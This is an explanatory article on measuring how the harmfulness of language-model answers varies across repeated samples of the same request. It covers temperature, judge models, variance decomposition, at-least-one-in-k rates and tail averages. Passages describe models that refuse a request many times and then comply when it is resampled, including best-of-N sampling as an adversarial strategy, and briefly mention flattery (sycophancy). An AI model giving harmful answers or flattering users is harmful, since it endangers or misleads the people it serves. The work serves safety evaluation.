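# Harmful output variance in language models: how it is measured and how it differs from the harm rate

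## What changes when a model answers the same request many times

Harmful output variance is how much the harmfulness of a language model's answers varies when it receives the same request many times. Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, and safety tests measure how often that training fails. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) observe in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* that these tests usually collect only one or a few answers per request. But the software picks each word partly by chance, so a model can refuse a request hundreds of times and then comply.

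A tester might send a model the same request for help with something dangerous 10,000 times, each time in a fresh conversation, and get 30 harmful answers. The figure of 30 is invented, but the scale is realistic. Angell and colleagues drew 10,000 answers to each of 313 harmful requests from each of five small open-weight models (models whose parameters anyone can download). Nobody could run this experiment on a person because, as Wang (2025) remarks in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, humans cannot completely forget what they thought the last time, whereas a model can start from the same point on every run.

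### How a model draws an answer

A model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each position it computes a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 1. The software picks one token and appends it to the text, and the model computes new scores for the next position. This repeats until the software picks a stop token or the text reaches a length limit. Each choice affects the later ones, so an answer that happens to open with "Sure" can continue very differently from one that opens with "I can't".

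Temperature is the setting that controls how random the pick is. It enters the softmax as a divisor. With z_i for the score of token i and T for the temperature, the formula in *BEAVER* (2025), a paper on verifying model outputs, is

P(token i) = e^(z_i / T) / Σ_j e^(z_j / T)

The model always picks the most probable token as the temperature T approaches 0 (greedy decoding), and all tokens become equally likely as T grows very large.

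Temperature can strongly affect how often a model gives a harmful answer. As a toy case, suppose the first token determines the whole answer and there are only two candidates, one that starts a refusal and one that starts a harmful answer. If the refusal token's logit is 5.8 higher, the harmful token never appears at temperature 0. Its probability is about 9 in a million at temperature 0.5, about 0.3% at temperature 1, and about 5% at temperature 2.

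Real answers depend on many tokens, and the measured effect of temperature on harm is much less consistent. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, compared temperatures of 0 and 0.7 on two small models that they had trained further on harmless data. The versions of Llama-3.2-1B always gave more harmful answers on average at 0.7, but the researchers could discern no effect for the versions of Mistral-7B. Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, found that Llama 3.1 8B had the lowest share of full compliance at temperature 1.0, the highest he tried. He suspects that the model's answers had become too incoherent to engage with the request. If so, the low compliance would not be a sign of safety.

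Other settings exclude unlikely tokens. Top-p sampling keeps the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities together reach a threshold and discards the rest. *The Safety Operator* (2026), a paper on safety instructions, uses a threshold of 0.95 and a temperature of 0.7. In the toy case, the refusing token alone exceeds that threshold, so the model never samples the harmful opening and the rate falls from 30 in 10,000 to zero. The probability of harm therefore depends on the decoding settings as well as the model, and a figure reported without those settings is incomplete.

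Testing at temperature 0 (greedy decoding) gives one answer even where the model's probabilities are widely spread, so it hides the variation that sampling would show, as Messing (2026) notes in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*. It also doesn't remove chance entirely. Larsen ran four models of 7 to 12 billion parameters five times each at temperature 0, and between 5% and 12% of prompts, depending on the model, still changed category between runs. He tentatively attributes this to tiny rounding differences in the arithmetic of graphics processors.

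Outside testers and customers cannot adjust the randomness of some of the newest commercial models by changing the temperature. Anthropic's *migration guide* for Claude Opus 5 lists an error for any request that sets the temperature to a non-default value, and the same holds for Claude Opus 4.7. In *GPT-5 models*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a user quotes a similar error message for GPT-5 mini, which accepts only a temperature of 1.

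### From an answer to a number

Testers can rarely read 10,000 answers per prompt, so they use a judge, a classifier or second language model that labels each answer as harmful or not, or scores how harmful it is. *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* (Zhang, 2026) describes the usual setup. A benchmark (a standard set of test prompts) supplies the requests, the model under test answers them, and the judge labels each answer harmful or not harmful. Some judges use more categories, such as Larsen's, which sorts answers into refusals, partial answers that give limited information with caveats, and full compliance.

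A severity score grades how harmful one answer is. The judge that Angell and colleagues used gives a score of 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1, and they converted the scores to yes/no labels by counting 0.75 and above as harmful. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) uses three levels, 0, 0.5 and 1.

The measured frequency of harm depends on the cutoff score at which an answer counts as harmful. Suppose that in the running example the 30 harmful answers score 1, another 70 score 0.5 because they give partial help, and the remaining 9,900 score 0. Lowering the cutoff from 0.75 to 0.5 raises the number of answers counted as harmful from 30 to 100, so the measured frequency more than triples even though the model is the same.

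A yes/no label also loses information. For one hate-speech prompt, Fraser and colleagues' judge marked an answer from each of their two models as fulfilling the request, though one answer was essentially harmless and the other highly toxic. To tell such answers apart, they added scores from Perspective API, a Google content moderation tool that rates text from 0 to 1. The score is the probability that a reader would find the text toxic, which is only a proxy for severity. A text that nearly everyone finds mildly offensive could score higher than a more damaging one that readers disagree about.

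### The quantities

The per-prompt harm probability, written p, is the chance that one sampled answer to a given prompt is harmful. In symbols, let x be the prompt, y an answer drawn from the model, and h(x, y) the judge's label, 1 for harmful and 0 for not. Then

p(x) = P[h(x, y) = 1]

Angell and colleagues call this quantity the query-risk. In the running example, with the cut at 0.75, the estimate is 30/10,000 = 0.003.

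The harm rate is the average of these probabilities over a set of prompts. For N prompts,

H = (1/N) Σ p(x_i)

A benchmark estimates H when it takes one answer per prompt and reports the percentage of harmful ones. It provides very little information about any single p, since one answer to the prompt in the example would be harmless 997 times in 1,000.

Variance is the average squared distance from the mean. The within-prompt variance measures how much harmfulness differs between repeated answers to one prompt. If s is the score of an answer and m the mean score for that prompt,

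Var(s | x) = E[(s − m)²]

where E stands for the average over repeated answers. With yes/no labels this comes to p(1 − p), which in the example is 0.003 × 0.997, or about 0.003. The variance nearly equals p itself, and that is no accident: when p is small, 1 − p is almost 1. The between-prompt variance is something else. It measures how much p(x), or the mean severity, differs from one prompt to the next.

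The tail is the rare, most harmful part of the distribution of outputs. To put a number on it, researchers can take the tail average, in full the conditional value at risk or CVaR, which is the mean severity of the worst fixed fraction of outputs. If q is the score that only a fraction α of the answers reach,

CVaR_α = E[s | s ≥ q]

The worst 1% of the 10,000 answers are the 30 that score 1 and the 70 that score 0.5, so their tail average is 0.65. The mean severity of all 10,000 is 0.0065.

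### Other things that go by the name of variance

Researchers use "variance" for several kinds of spread, any of which can produce a count of 30 harmful answers in 10,000.

| What differs between the answers | What could lie behind 30 harmful answers in 10,000 |
|---|---|
| Only the random draw | One prompt with p = 0.003 |
| The prompt: 10,000 requests, one answer each | 30 requests that the model always answers harmfully, and 9,970 that it never does |
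| The wording: ten versions of one request, 1,000 answers each | One version with p = 0.03 and nine with p = 0 |
| The training run: ten retrained copies of the model, 1,000 answers each | One copy with p = 0.03 and nine with p = 0 |
| The judge's labels | 30 refusals that the judge mislabelled, and a true p of 0 |

This section covers the spread in the first row. When someone asks the same model the same thing twice, this is the only spread that comes from the model.

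Wang separates the first two rows for mathematics and coding tests. Prediction noise comes from generating different answers to a fixed question, data noise comes from the choice of questions, and their variances add up to the total variance. In comparisons between pairs of models, Wang found that prediction noise was typically larger than data noise. This may not hold for harm, where a model may refuse most prompts every time. The spread may also differ between small and large models. *CyclicJudge* (2026), a study of general answer quality, reports that the spread between repeated answers on the MT-Bench benchmark shrank as models became more capable. Most published work on repeated harmful answers uses small open-weight models, so its figures may well overstate the spread in larger ones.

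Rewordings of a request are different prompts, each with its own p, even though a user would regard them as the same request. Angell and colleagues found that even innocent rewrites can shift p by several orders of magnitude. If a tester pools answers to several wordings, the spread will include differences between wordings that a user who sticks to one wording would never see.

Retrained copies of a model differ because training involves chance, for instance in the order of the examples. To separate this effect from resampling, Fraser and colleagues ran one fine-tuned model through the same 440 unsafe requests five times, and also fine-tuned five copies on identical data with different random seeds (the numbers that start a random process). In the most extreme case, the share of requests fulfilled was 0.73 with one seed and 0.82 with another, a gap of about 40 requests. These copies had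 one billion parameters each, but hardly anyone can run the comparison on large models because, according to *Signal and Noise* (2025), training them repeatedly with different seeds costs too much.

Two papers can both report "variance across seeds" and measure unrelated things. In Larsen's experiments, the seed controls the random sampling of an answer from one finished model. In the fine-tuning runs of Fraser and colleagues, it controls the randomness in the training that produces the model.

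Temperature causes similar confusion. Larsen's headline figure, that 18% to 28% of prompts changed category depending on the model, pools answers from four temperatures, so it mixes chance with the effect of changing the temperature. He also reports each temperature separately, and those are the figures to use for resampling. Messing seems right that temperature is more like a dose than a source of noise, and that testers should hold it fixed and report it.

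The measured harm rate also depends on the judge. Zhang kept every answer fixed and changed one model's measured harm rate by up to 24.2 percentage points by rewording the judge's instructions. Messing found that the choice of judge was the largest source of variance on a safety benchmark. *The Safety Operator* runs its judge at temperature 0 to keep the judge's randomness out of the result. This is sensible, but it does not correct mistakes the judge makes every time.

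If a tester combines all these sources of variation into one figure, a fall in "variance" can have many causes. A more consistent judge or a narrower set of test prompts would lower it without changing the model or making its next answer any safer.

Suppose a developer makes the harmfulness of a model's answers less variable while the prompt, wording, model copy, temperature and judge all stay fixed. In the running example, the developer seems only to have made harmful answers less frequent, since cutting them from 30 to 3 lowers both the harm rate p and the variance about tenfold. One view is therefore that the harm rate is enough, and that any remaining spread is a consequence of the rate or noise in the measurement. A second view is that repetition reveals a risk the average hides, because people send the same requests again and again, and one harmful answer may be enough to do damage.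 A third is that the variance is informative in itself, because it shows whether a model's failures are erratic lapses or a consistent tendency to do the wrong thing.

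## How the harm rate, the variance and the tail are related

The following arithmetic holds whichever of the three views is right. When a judge gives only yes/no labels, the harm rate determines the total variance, but not how much of it lies within prompts and how much between them. With graded severity scores, two models can have the same mean but different variances, or the same mean and variance but different worst answers. The lettered models below are illustrations with invented numbers.

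### One prompt

Squaring a yes/no label h changes nothing, since it is either 1 or 0, so the average of h² equals the average of h, which is p. The within-prompt variance is therefore

Var(h | x) = E[h²] − (E[h])² = p − p² = p(1 − p)

If someone draws two answers to the same prompt, the chance that one is harmful and the other harmless is 2p(1 − p), twice the variance. So the variance, which depends only on p, measures how often repeated answers differ in whether they are harmful.

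The variance is 0 when the harm rate p is 0, rises to a maximum of 0.25 at p = 0.5, and returns to 0 at p = 1. When p is below 0.5, the rate and the variance rise and fall together.

When the probability p of a harmful answer is above 0.5, the relation reverses, and the variance falls as p rises. Suppose a model always answers some prompt harmfully, and a developer trains it until it refuses half the time. The harm rate on that prompt has halved, but the variance has risen from 0 to 0.25. Training that rewarded only low variance could then push the model back to p = 1 as easily as down to p = 0.

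Relative measures of spread are even more awkward for rare harms. Dividing the standard deviation (the square root of the variance) by the mean gives about 18 for a model with 30 harmful answers in 10,000, and about 58 for a model with 3. By this measure the second model looks about three times as erratic, even though it gives harmful answers a tenth as often.

### Many prompts with the same harm rate

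Now pick a prompt at random and draw one answer to it. The label is 1 with probability m, the harm rate, so the same argument gives a total variance of m(1 − m). The law of total variance splits this into two parts:

m(1 − m) = E[p(1 − p)] + Var(p)

The first term on the right is the average within-prompt variance, m − E[p²], and the second is the between-prompt variance, E[p²] − m². The E[p²] terms cancel, so the sum depends only on m.

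*Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (Latif, Dailey and colleagues, 2026) applies this law to safety labels. The starting model, the small open-weight VibeThinker-3B, gave unsafe responses 15.4% of the time, so the total variance of its labels was 0.131 regardless of how the failures were spread over prompts. One of the paper's training methods cut the rate to 9.9%, which lowered the total variance to 0.090. This drop in variance follows from the lower rate, so it is not a separate benefit.

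At a fixed harm rate, the total variance is also fixed, so variance can only shift between the within-prompt and between-prompt parts. Wang found such a shift on CRUXEval, a test of reasoning about code. At a temperature of 0.8, most of the variance came from differences between repeated answers to the same question. At 0.2, most of it came from differences between questions, while the total stayed similar. CRUXEval doesn't measure harm, but the same shift probably occurs in harm measurements, because a low temperature tends to push each prompt's p towards 0 or 1.

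Models A and B are the two extremes. In model A every prompt has p = 0.01. In model B one prompt in 100 always gets a harmful answer and the other 99 never do.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Harm rate | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Average within-prompt variance | 0.0099 | 0 |
| Between-prompt variance | 0 | 0.0099 |
| Total variance | 0.0099 | 0.0099 |
| Prompts with at least one harmful answer in 100 tries | 63% | 1% |

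A benchmark that takes one answer per prompt reports about 1% for both. Repeated answers can separate them. If a tester draws K answers per prompt and averages the labels for each prompt, the variance of those averages is, as Latif and colleagues write it,

Var(p) + (1/K) E[p(1 − p)]

With 100 answers per prompt this falls to 0.000099 for A and stays at 0.0099 for B. (Estimating the two parts from a realistic number of answers is a separate problem.)

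Real models fall between A and B. Broadwater (2026), in *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling*, sent about 225 prompts to four models, three times each, at temperature 0. About 14.4% of the answers failed, but 81.7% of the prompt–model pairs had no failures in three tries. That share would have been 63% if every pair had p = 0.144, as in model A, and 85.6% if every pair either always or never failed, as in model B. The observed share is much nearer to B. One of the four models failed far more often than the others, but this explains little of the gap from A, since allowing for it only raises the 63% to about 65%.

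But testing at temperature 0 pushes any model towards B, and the split could be quite different at ordinary temperatures. The failures also included incoherent answers, which are not harmful in the usual sense.

### Asking again

The last row of the table follows from the at-least-one-in-k formula. One answer is harmless with probability 1 − p, and k independent answers are all harmless with probability (1 − p)^k. The chance of at least one harmful answer to a given prompt is therefore 1 − (1 − p)^k, and the at-least-one-in-k rate is the average of this over prompts:

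R_k = 1 − E[(1 − p)^k]

*How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) derives the formula for repeated attempts at a problem, and *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) applies it to harmful outputs. The formula assumes that each attempt starts in a fresh conversation with the same p, and that the attempts are independent. The independence assumption may fail when many copies of a model act together.

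For model A, R_100 is 1 − 0.99^100, or 63%. For model B it is 1%, because the 99 safe prompts stay safe and the harmful one already fails on the first try.

The reason is the shape of (1 − p)^k, the chance of getting through k tries without harm. The curve is convex: it drops steeply at first and then flattens. With k = 100, raising p from 0 to 0.01 takes the chance from 100% to 37%, and raising it all the way from 0.01 to 1 can only remove the remaining 37 points. So a little risk on every prompt does far more damage to this chance than a lot of risk on a few. Jensen's inequality puts this in general form. The average of a convex function is at least the function of the average, so at a fixed harm rate m any spread in p between prompts raises the average chance of no harm and lowers R_k. It follows that

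m ≤ R_k ≤ 1 − (1 − m)^k

A model with a harm rate of 1% can fail on anywhere from 1% of prompts (model B) to 63% (model A) within 100 tries.

*Self-Hinting Language Models Enhance Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves a similar result for 1 − (1 − p)^G − p^G, the chance that G attempts include both a success and a failure. If the mean of p is fixed, more spread in p can only lower the average of this quantity. When p is the chance of a harmful answer, that average is the expected share of prompts that give both harmful and harmless answers. With 100 tries per prompt, it is 63% for model A and zero for model B.

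For two tries, the between-prompt variance is exactly the correction that the harm rate needs:

R_2 = 2m − m² − Var(p)

The harm rate and the variance do not determine how many prompts produce a harmful answer over more tries. Suppose that in one model 2% of prompts have p = 0.5 and the rest have p = 0, while in another 0.5% of prompts have p = 1 and the rest have p = 0.005. Both models have a harm rate of about 1%, and in both about half the variance lies between prompts. Within 100 tries, 2% of the first model's prompts produce a harmful answer, against 40% of the second's. The difference comes from the second model's many prompts with a small but nonzero p, which barely affect the variance.

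Schaeffer and colleagues show how much these low-probability prompts matter when k is large. For a single problem, the chance that all k attempts fail shrinks exponentially as k grows. The average of this chance over many problems can shrink much more slowly, as a power of k, if enough of them have a tiny chance of success per attempt. For harm, this means that other prompts can keep producing their first harmful answers long after the prompts most likely to elicit harm have produced theirs.

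The order of two models can change with k, the number of tries per prompt. On one try, model A has half the harm rate of a model in which 2% of prompts always fail. On two tries they are almost level, and on three tries nearly 3% of model A's prompts have produced a harmful answer, against 2% for the other model. Angell and colleagues found a similar reversal in real models. A small Llama model gave harmful answers to fewer requests than Qwen2.5-7B did, but to more requests after 1,000 samples of each.

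Small samples can also make a uniform risk look like a mixture of safe and unsafe prompts. *Stochastic CHAOS* sorts prompts by one greedy answer and eight sampled ones. A prompt is "robustly safe" if all nine are harmless, and a "concealed risk" if the greedy answer is harmless but at least one sampled answer is harmful. If model A's greedy answers are all harmless, about 92% of prompts would count as robustly safe and 8% as concealed risks, even though every prompt has the same p.

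R_k is easily confused with an estimate of p. Broadwater reports that estimated failure probabilities rose as the number of samples grew from one, and settled only after 20 to 50 samples for most prompts. But if the tries are independent, as Broadwater assumes, the share of harmful answers equals p on average for any number of samples, and only the at-least-one rate has to rise. A rise in the estimates needs another explanation, such as chance or a cumulative way of counting.

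How much the gap between 63% and 1% matters depends on how much damage repeated harmful answers to the same request do. Suppose a tester sends 100 prompts 100 times each. Both models give about 100 harmful answers in 10,000, but model A spreads them over about 63 prompts, while model B gives all of them in response to one. If each harmful answer does the same damage, the two models are equally dangerous. If the first harmful answer to a request does nearly all the damage, because the person asking then has what they wanted, model A is about 63 times as dangerous.

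The gap also disappears if the person never repeats a request. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) separates repeated attempts at one request from attempts that each use a new random request. With a new request each time, every attempt has the same chance m of a harmful answer, so the chance of at least one harmful answer in k attempts is 1 − (1 − m)^k. For both models that is 63% in 100 attempts, because it depends only on the harm rate and the number of attempts.

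### Graded severity

Yes/no labels allow only two scores, so the mean determines the variance. For a severity score s between 0 and 1, the variance can be anything from 0 to m(1 − m), where m is now the mean severity. It reaches that maximum only if every score is 0 or 1.

Model C always scores 0.1. Model D scores 1 on 10% of its answers and 0 on the rest. Both have a mean severity of 0.1, but C has no variance and D has a variance of 0.09, the highest possible for this mean.

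A tester who converts these scores to yes/no labels has to choose a threshold. If a developer retrained model D and ended up with model C, the variance would fall to zero and the mean severity would stay the same. The measured harm rate would fall from 10% to zero with a threshold of 0.75, but rise from 10% to 100% with a threshold of 0.05. A lower variance can therefore lower or raise the measured rate, depending on the threshold.

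The right threshold depends on the use. In *Conformal Tail Risk Control for Large Language Model Alignment*, Chen, Shen and colleagues (2025) give the example of a sentence with a toxicity score of 0.85 that could be very toxic in a workplace conversation but acceptable in historical research.

The judge's instructions also help to set the threshold, often unintentionally. Across the versions of the instructions that Zhang tried, the measured harm rate of DeepSeek V3 ranged from 13.3% to 37.5%, so by the formula m(1 − m) the total variance of its labels ranged from 0.115 to 0.234. Most of the effect came from surface wording. Across six models, the range of the measured rate averaged 13.4 percentage points over all versions and 10.8 points over versions that differed only in phrasing.

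Whether model C or model D is more dangerous depends on how real damage grows with the score. If damage grows faster than the score, for example as its square, D does ten times as much damage as C (0.1 against 0.01). If it grows more slowly, for example as the square root, C does about three times as much as D (0.32 against 0.1). Damage from instructions for something dangerous may grow faster than the score, since a tenth of the instructions could be useless. Damage from insults may grow more slowly, since a mild insult to every user could be worse than a severe one to every tenth user.

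### The tail

The variance squares each score's distance from the mean, so it gives extra weight to extreme answers. One might hope that the mean and the variance together would pin down the tail. They don't. Let severity be open-ended, and compare two more models. Model X does a harm of 10 with probability 0.01 and otherwise none. Model Y does a harm of 5.26 with probability 0.01805, a harm of 100 with probability 0.00005 (one answer in 20,000), and otherwise none. Up to rounding,

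X: mean = 10 × 0.01 = 0.1; variance = 10² × 0.01 − 0.1² = 0.99

Y: mean = 5.26 × 0.01805 + 100 × 0.00005 = 0.1; variance = 5.26² × 0.01805 + 100² × 0.00005 − 0.1² = 0.99

Models X and Y have the same mean and variance, but Y's worst answers are ten times worse than anything X produces. The variance still limits how often severe harm can occur. By Cantelli's inequality, a standard result, a model with this mean and variance can do a harm of 100 or more in at most about one in 10,000 answers. The actual frequency could be anywhere from zero to that limit, and for a severe enough harm that range is too wide to be useful.

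A judge whose scale stopped at 10 would give model Y's worst answers the same score as X's, and Y would look slightly safer.

Researchers describe the tail itself with a quantile or a tail average. For the worst fraction α of answers, the quantile q is the lowest score that at most a fraction α of the answers exceed. Financial researchers call this quantile value at risk. *Elicitability and its Application in Risk Management* (2017) describes the quantile as the smallest loss among the worst cases and the tail average as the expected loss in them.

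The simple formula E[s | s ≥ q] can understate the tail average when many answers share the score q. The boundary of the tail may then cut through a lump of equal scores, and the formula counts the whole lump along with any worse answers. Acerbi and Tasche (2002), in *On the coherence of Expected Shortfall*, give a definition that counts only as much of the lump as the tail needs. They treat losses as low values. With high scores as the bad ones, it reads

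CVaR_α = (1/α) { E[s · 1(s > q)] + q · (α − P(s > q)) }

where 1(s > q) is 1 for answers that score above q and 0 for the others. The first term adds up the answers strictly above the quantile, and the second fills the rest of the tail with answers that score exactly q. *Conditional Value-at-Risk* (2015) presents the same calculation as a weighted average of the quantile and the mean loss beyond it.

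For model C the tail average is 0.1 at every fraction, since all its answers are the same. Model D is more interesting.

| Worst fraction of answers | Model C, tail average | Model D, quantile | Model D, tail average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10% | 0.1 | 0 | 1 |
| 20% | 0.1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 50% | 0.1 | 0 | 0.2 |

When the tail is the highest-scoring 20% of answers, it contains all the answers that score 1 (10% of the total) and an equal number that score 0, so its average is 0.5. If the tail includes every answer, its average is the mean, 0.1.

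Model D's quantile drops from 1 to 0 as the fraction reaches 10%, so a tester who used the quantile at 10% would report no harm. Acerbi and Tasche prove that the tail average has no such jumps. Chen and colleagues prefer the tail average for language models because a quantile doesn't reflect how bad the answers beyond it are, and therefore often understates the tail.

The tail average still depends on the fraction, as models X and Y show.

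| Worst fraction of answers | Model X, tail average | Model Y, tail average |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2 | 2 |
| 1% | 10 | 5.7 |
| 0.1% | 10 | 10 |
| 0.01% | 10 | 53 |

At 5%, the tail includes every harmful answer from both models, so they score the same, as they do on the mean. At 1%, model X looks worse, and model Y's rare catastrophe dominates only at fractions below 0.1%. A developer who trained a model to improve the worst 1% of answers could therefore prefer Y.

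There is also a choice about which answers to rank. Chen and colleagues pool answers to all prompts into one distribution. Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, who train models on the tail average, compute it separately for each prompt and then average over prompts. *SHARP* (2026), a study of social harms, averages over the worst 5% of prompts. With yes/no labels, and with each prompt scored by its p in the last case, models A and B come out like this:

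| What the worst 5% refers to | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| All answers, pooled | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| The answers to each prompt, then averaged over prompts | 0.2 | 0.01 |
| The prompts | 0.01 | 0.2 |

Pooling gives the models the same value, and the other two methods rank them in opposite orders. For a single prompt, the per-prompt tail equals p/α until it reaches 1, so it rises quickly at small p and then flattens. The chance of at least one harmful output when the prompt is asked k times, 1 − (1 − p)^k, behaves much the same way when k is about 1/α. The per-prompt tail is therefore higher for models that carry a small risk on every prompt, while a tail taken over prompts is higher for models with a few very bad prompts.

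*SHARP* reports that models with similar average risk differed sharply on the worst 5% of prompts. On that worst 5%, LLaMA-3 405B averaged 8.40 on the study's risk scale, more than four times the figure for the lowest-risk model. Real models, like invented ones, can therefore have similar means but very different tails. But because the study ranks prompts, we can't tell from this result which of these models would be most dangerous to someone who sends the same prompt 100 times.

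## The case that the harm rate is enough and the rest is measurement noise

Suppose a tester knows the exact probability p of a harmful answer for every prompt in a set. If the labels are yes/no and each answer comes from a fresh conversation, repeated sampling adds no information. The answers to one prompt behave like tosses of a weighted coin. Any particular sequence of K answers with c harmful ones has probability p^c (1 − p)^(K − c), so the order of the answers gives no information about p beyond the count c. The value of p also determines the probability of every result that repeated sampling could produce. With p = 0.003, for example, the chance that five answers do not all get the same label is about 1.5%. A tester who sees four refusals and one harmful answer therefore hasn't found a second defect separate from the 0.3% harm rate.

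On this view, differences between runs of a safety test are sampling error, like the differences between two opinion polls taken on the same day, so testers should average the runs and report the remaining error.

Evaluation statistics generally treats random variation in scores as noise. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, splits each score into a mean for the question and a random part that averages zero, and aims to reduce the random part. Wang calls it prediction noise. Neither claims that the harm rate is all that matters. Miller's examples are tests of mathematics, coding and reading comprehension, and Wang's data all come from tests of correctness, so this view of harm extends their methods to a case they did not study.

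### Estimating the components

A tester with K answers to each of N prompts can estimate both parts of the variance. If c of the K answers to a prompt are harmful, the simplest estimate of its within-prompt variance is (c/K)(1 − c/K). This is slightly too low on average because the answers lie closer to their own mean than to p, the prompt's true probability of a harmful answer. Multiplying by K/(K − 1) corrects the bias, and averaging the corrected values over all N prompts estimates E[p(1 − p)].

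The variance of the N prompt means, which on average is Var(p) + E[p(1 − p)]/K, still includes some luck, so the tester has to subtract the second term to get the between-prompt variance. Suppose the prompt means have a variance of 0.030, the within-prompt variance is 0.08, and K = 8. Then

Var(p) = 0.030 − 0.08/8 = 0.020

Without the subtraction, the tester would overstate the between-prompt variance by half. The total variance is 0.020 + 0.08 = 0.10, which corresponds to a harm rate of about 11%.

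Adding prompts does not fix an uncorrected estimate, because the error is there on every prompt. Wang estimated how much the gap between two models varied from question to question on a mathematics test with five answers per question. Without the correction, the estimates were typically off by 70%, even with 2,000 questions.

Taking the variance of the overall scores from K runs of the whole benchmark discards what the tester knows about individual prompts. In Wang's simulation of five runs on 100 questions with p = 0.5, the estimate from overall scores was about 500 times as variable as the estimate from individual questions. The difference is much smaller for rare harms, with the same calculation giving a factor of about 3.5 at p = 0.01.

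### How far averaging helps

The standard error is the typical distance between an estimate and the true value. For the harm rate it is

SE = √( (Var(p) + E[p(1 − p)]/K) / N )

Only the within-prompt part of the variance shrinks as K grows. In Miller's example, the questions' success probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Compared with one answer per question, two answers cut the variance of the estimate by a third, four cut it by half, and no number can cut it by more than two-thirds. The standard error, which is the square root of that variance, falls by 18%, 29% and at most 42%.

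Harm probabilities are rarely spread so evenly. Repetition helps most when every prompt has the same p, and achieves nothing when each prompt either always or never gets a harmful answer. The invented case above lies in between. With 200 prompts, its standard errors in percentage points are:

| Answers per prompt | 200 prompts, repeated | The same number of answers, each to a new prompt |
|---|---|---|
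| 1 | 2.2 | 2.2 |
| 2 | 1.7 | 1.6 |
| 4 | 1.4 | 1.1 |
| 8 | 1.2 | 0.8 |

Adding new prompts works better than repeating old ones because it reduces both parts of the variance. Messing found this on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, where asking every question three times gave 1.6 to 2.4 times as much error as a better-planned use of the same number of calls. But good new prompts take work to write, while repeats take only computing time.

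The figures in the table apply when the prompts are a sample from a wider population. A tester who cares only about these 200 prompts can drop Var(p) from the formula, which leaves a standard error of 0.7 points with eight answers per prompt.

Testers can easily make the error bars too narrow. A tester who treats the 1,600 answers as independent gets a standard error of 0.8 points instead of 1.2, and Miller warns against this. Treating related questions as independent also makes the standard error too small. On DROP, a reading test with many questions per passage, Miller found that the correct standard error was about three times the naive one. Safety benchmarks can have this structure too. The full version of SORRY-Bench, part of which Fraser and colleagues used, contains several rewordings of each request.

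Miller also advises against lowering the temperature to remove the noise. In his example, probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1 across questions. If each answer is a single token, greedy decoding turns every probability above one half into 1 and the rest into 0, which triples the between-question variance from 1/12 to 1/4. It can also shift the average, since rare harmful answers may disappear.

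Testers can compare two models more precisely by giving both the same prompts and subtracting the results prompt by prompt. This removes much of the between-prompt variance, because the same questions tend to be hard for different models. In Wang's December 2025 paper, the variance that remains at ordinary temperatures tends to be mostly prediction noise, which comes from the random draw of each answer. On a mathematics test, the standard error from the choice of questions was typically less than half of that from the random draw. On HumanEval, a coding test with 164 problems, two models that each solve about half the problems must differ by about 11 percentage points for a single unpaired run to distinguish them. Pairing the results and averaging over repeated runs reduces this to between 2 and 4 points.

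That is a large gain for a bit of extra computing, though harm measurements may have less prediction noise to remove.

### Noise from the judge

Some of the variation between runs comes from the judge rather than the model under test. Tamba (2026), in *Necessary but Not Sufficient*, examined aisev, an open-source safety-testing program from Japan's AI Safety Institute. The program called its judge model without setting a temperature, so the provider applied its default of 1.0. Borderline answers then switched between pass and fail on identical runs, with disagreement of up to about 50% over 20 runs. Setting the temperature to 0 reduced the switching, but one or two of seven borderline answers still changed verdict.

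Seven borderline answers are weak evidence of how often this happens across a whole benchmark. On the safety benchmark that Messing analysed, 94% of the answers were safe, most of them unambiguously, and the judges disagreed mostly about the rest. But a model near a pass mark could pass or fail by luck if the tester grades each answer only once.

A tester can measure judge noise by grading the same answer several times. This adds a level to the decomposition. With J gradings of each answer, the variance of a prompt's mean score is

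V_prompt + V_answer/K + V_judge/(KJ)

where the three terms come from differences between prompts, between answers to a prompt, and between gradings of an answer. With only one grading per answer, the last two terms merge, and the tester will mistake the judge's inconsistency for the model's.

Averaging often works well for graded scores. In *Detecting and Controlling Sycophancy with Cascading Linear Features*, a 2026 paper on models that flatter their users, a judge scored 30 answers five times at each of three temperatures. The average standard deviation of the repeated scores rose from 0.07 at temperature 0 to 1.01 at temperature 1.0. But the mean scores tracked the intended level of sycophancy equally well at every temperature, with a rank correlation of about 0.88. The test was easy because the answers came from three widely separated levels of sycophancy.

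Judge errors matter more when the labels are yes/no and the harm is rare. Suppose the true p is 0.003 and the judge catches every harmful answer but wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones at random. The measured rate is then 0.003 + 0.997 × 0.01, or about 1.3%, more than four times the true rate. Drawing more answers makes the estimate more precise but doesn't correct this error. Grading each answer three times and taking the majority verdict would lower the measured rate to about 0.33%, but only if the judge's mistakes are independent from one grading to the next.

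A judge's errors often persist when it rereads the same answer. *Safer or Luckier?* (2025) compared 11 judge models and found that apologetic wording alone could skew their preferences by up to 98%, and that wording is the same on every reading. *A Coin Flip for Safety*, an audit against 6,642 human-verified labels, found that the usual checks on judges don't account for how much the style of answers changes between models and under attack. A judge that does well in validation can therefore do badly on answers from a different model or answers produced under attack.

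Physics marking allows a direct comparison of judge noise and judge bias. In *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats* (2026), raising the judge's temperature from 0 to 0.8 barely affected its average marking error, but giving it a false model solution instead of a correct one roughly tripled the error, from about 0.11 to 0.36.

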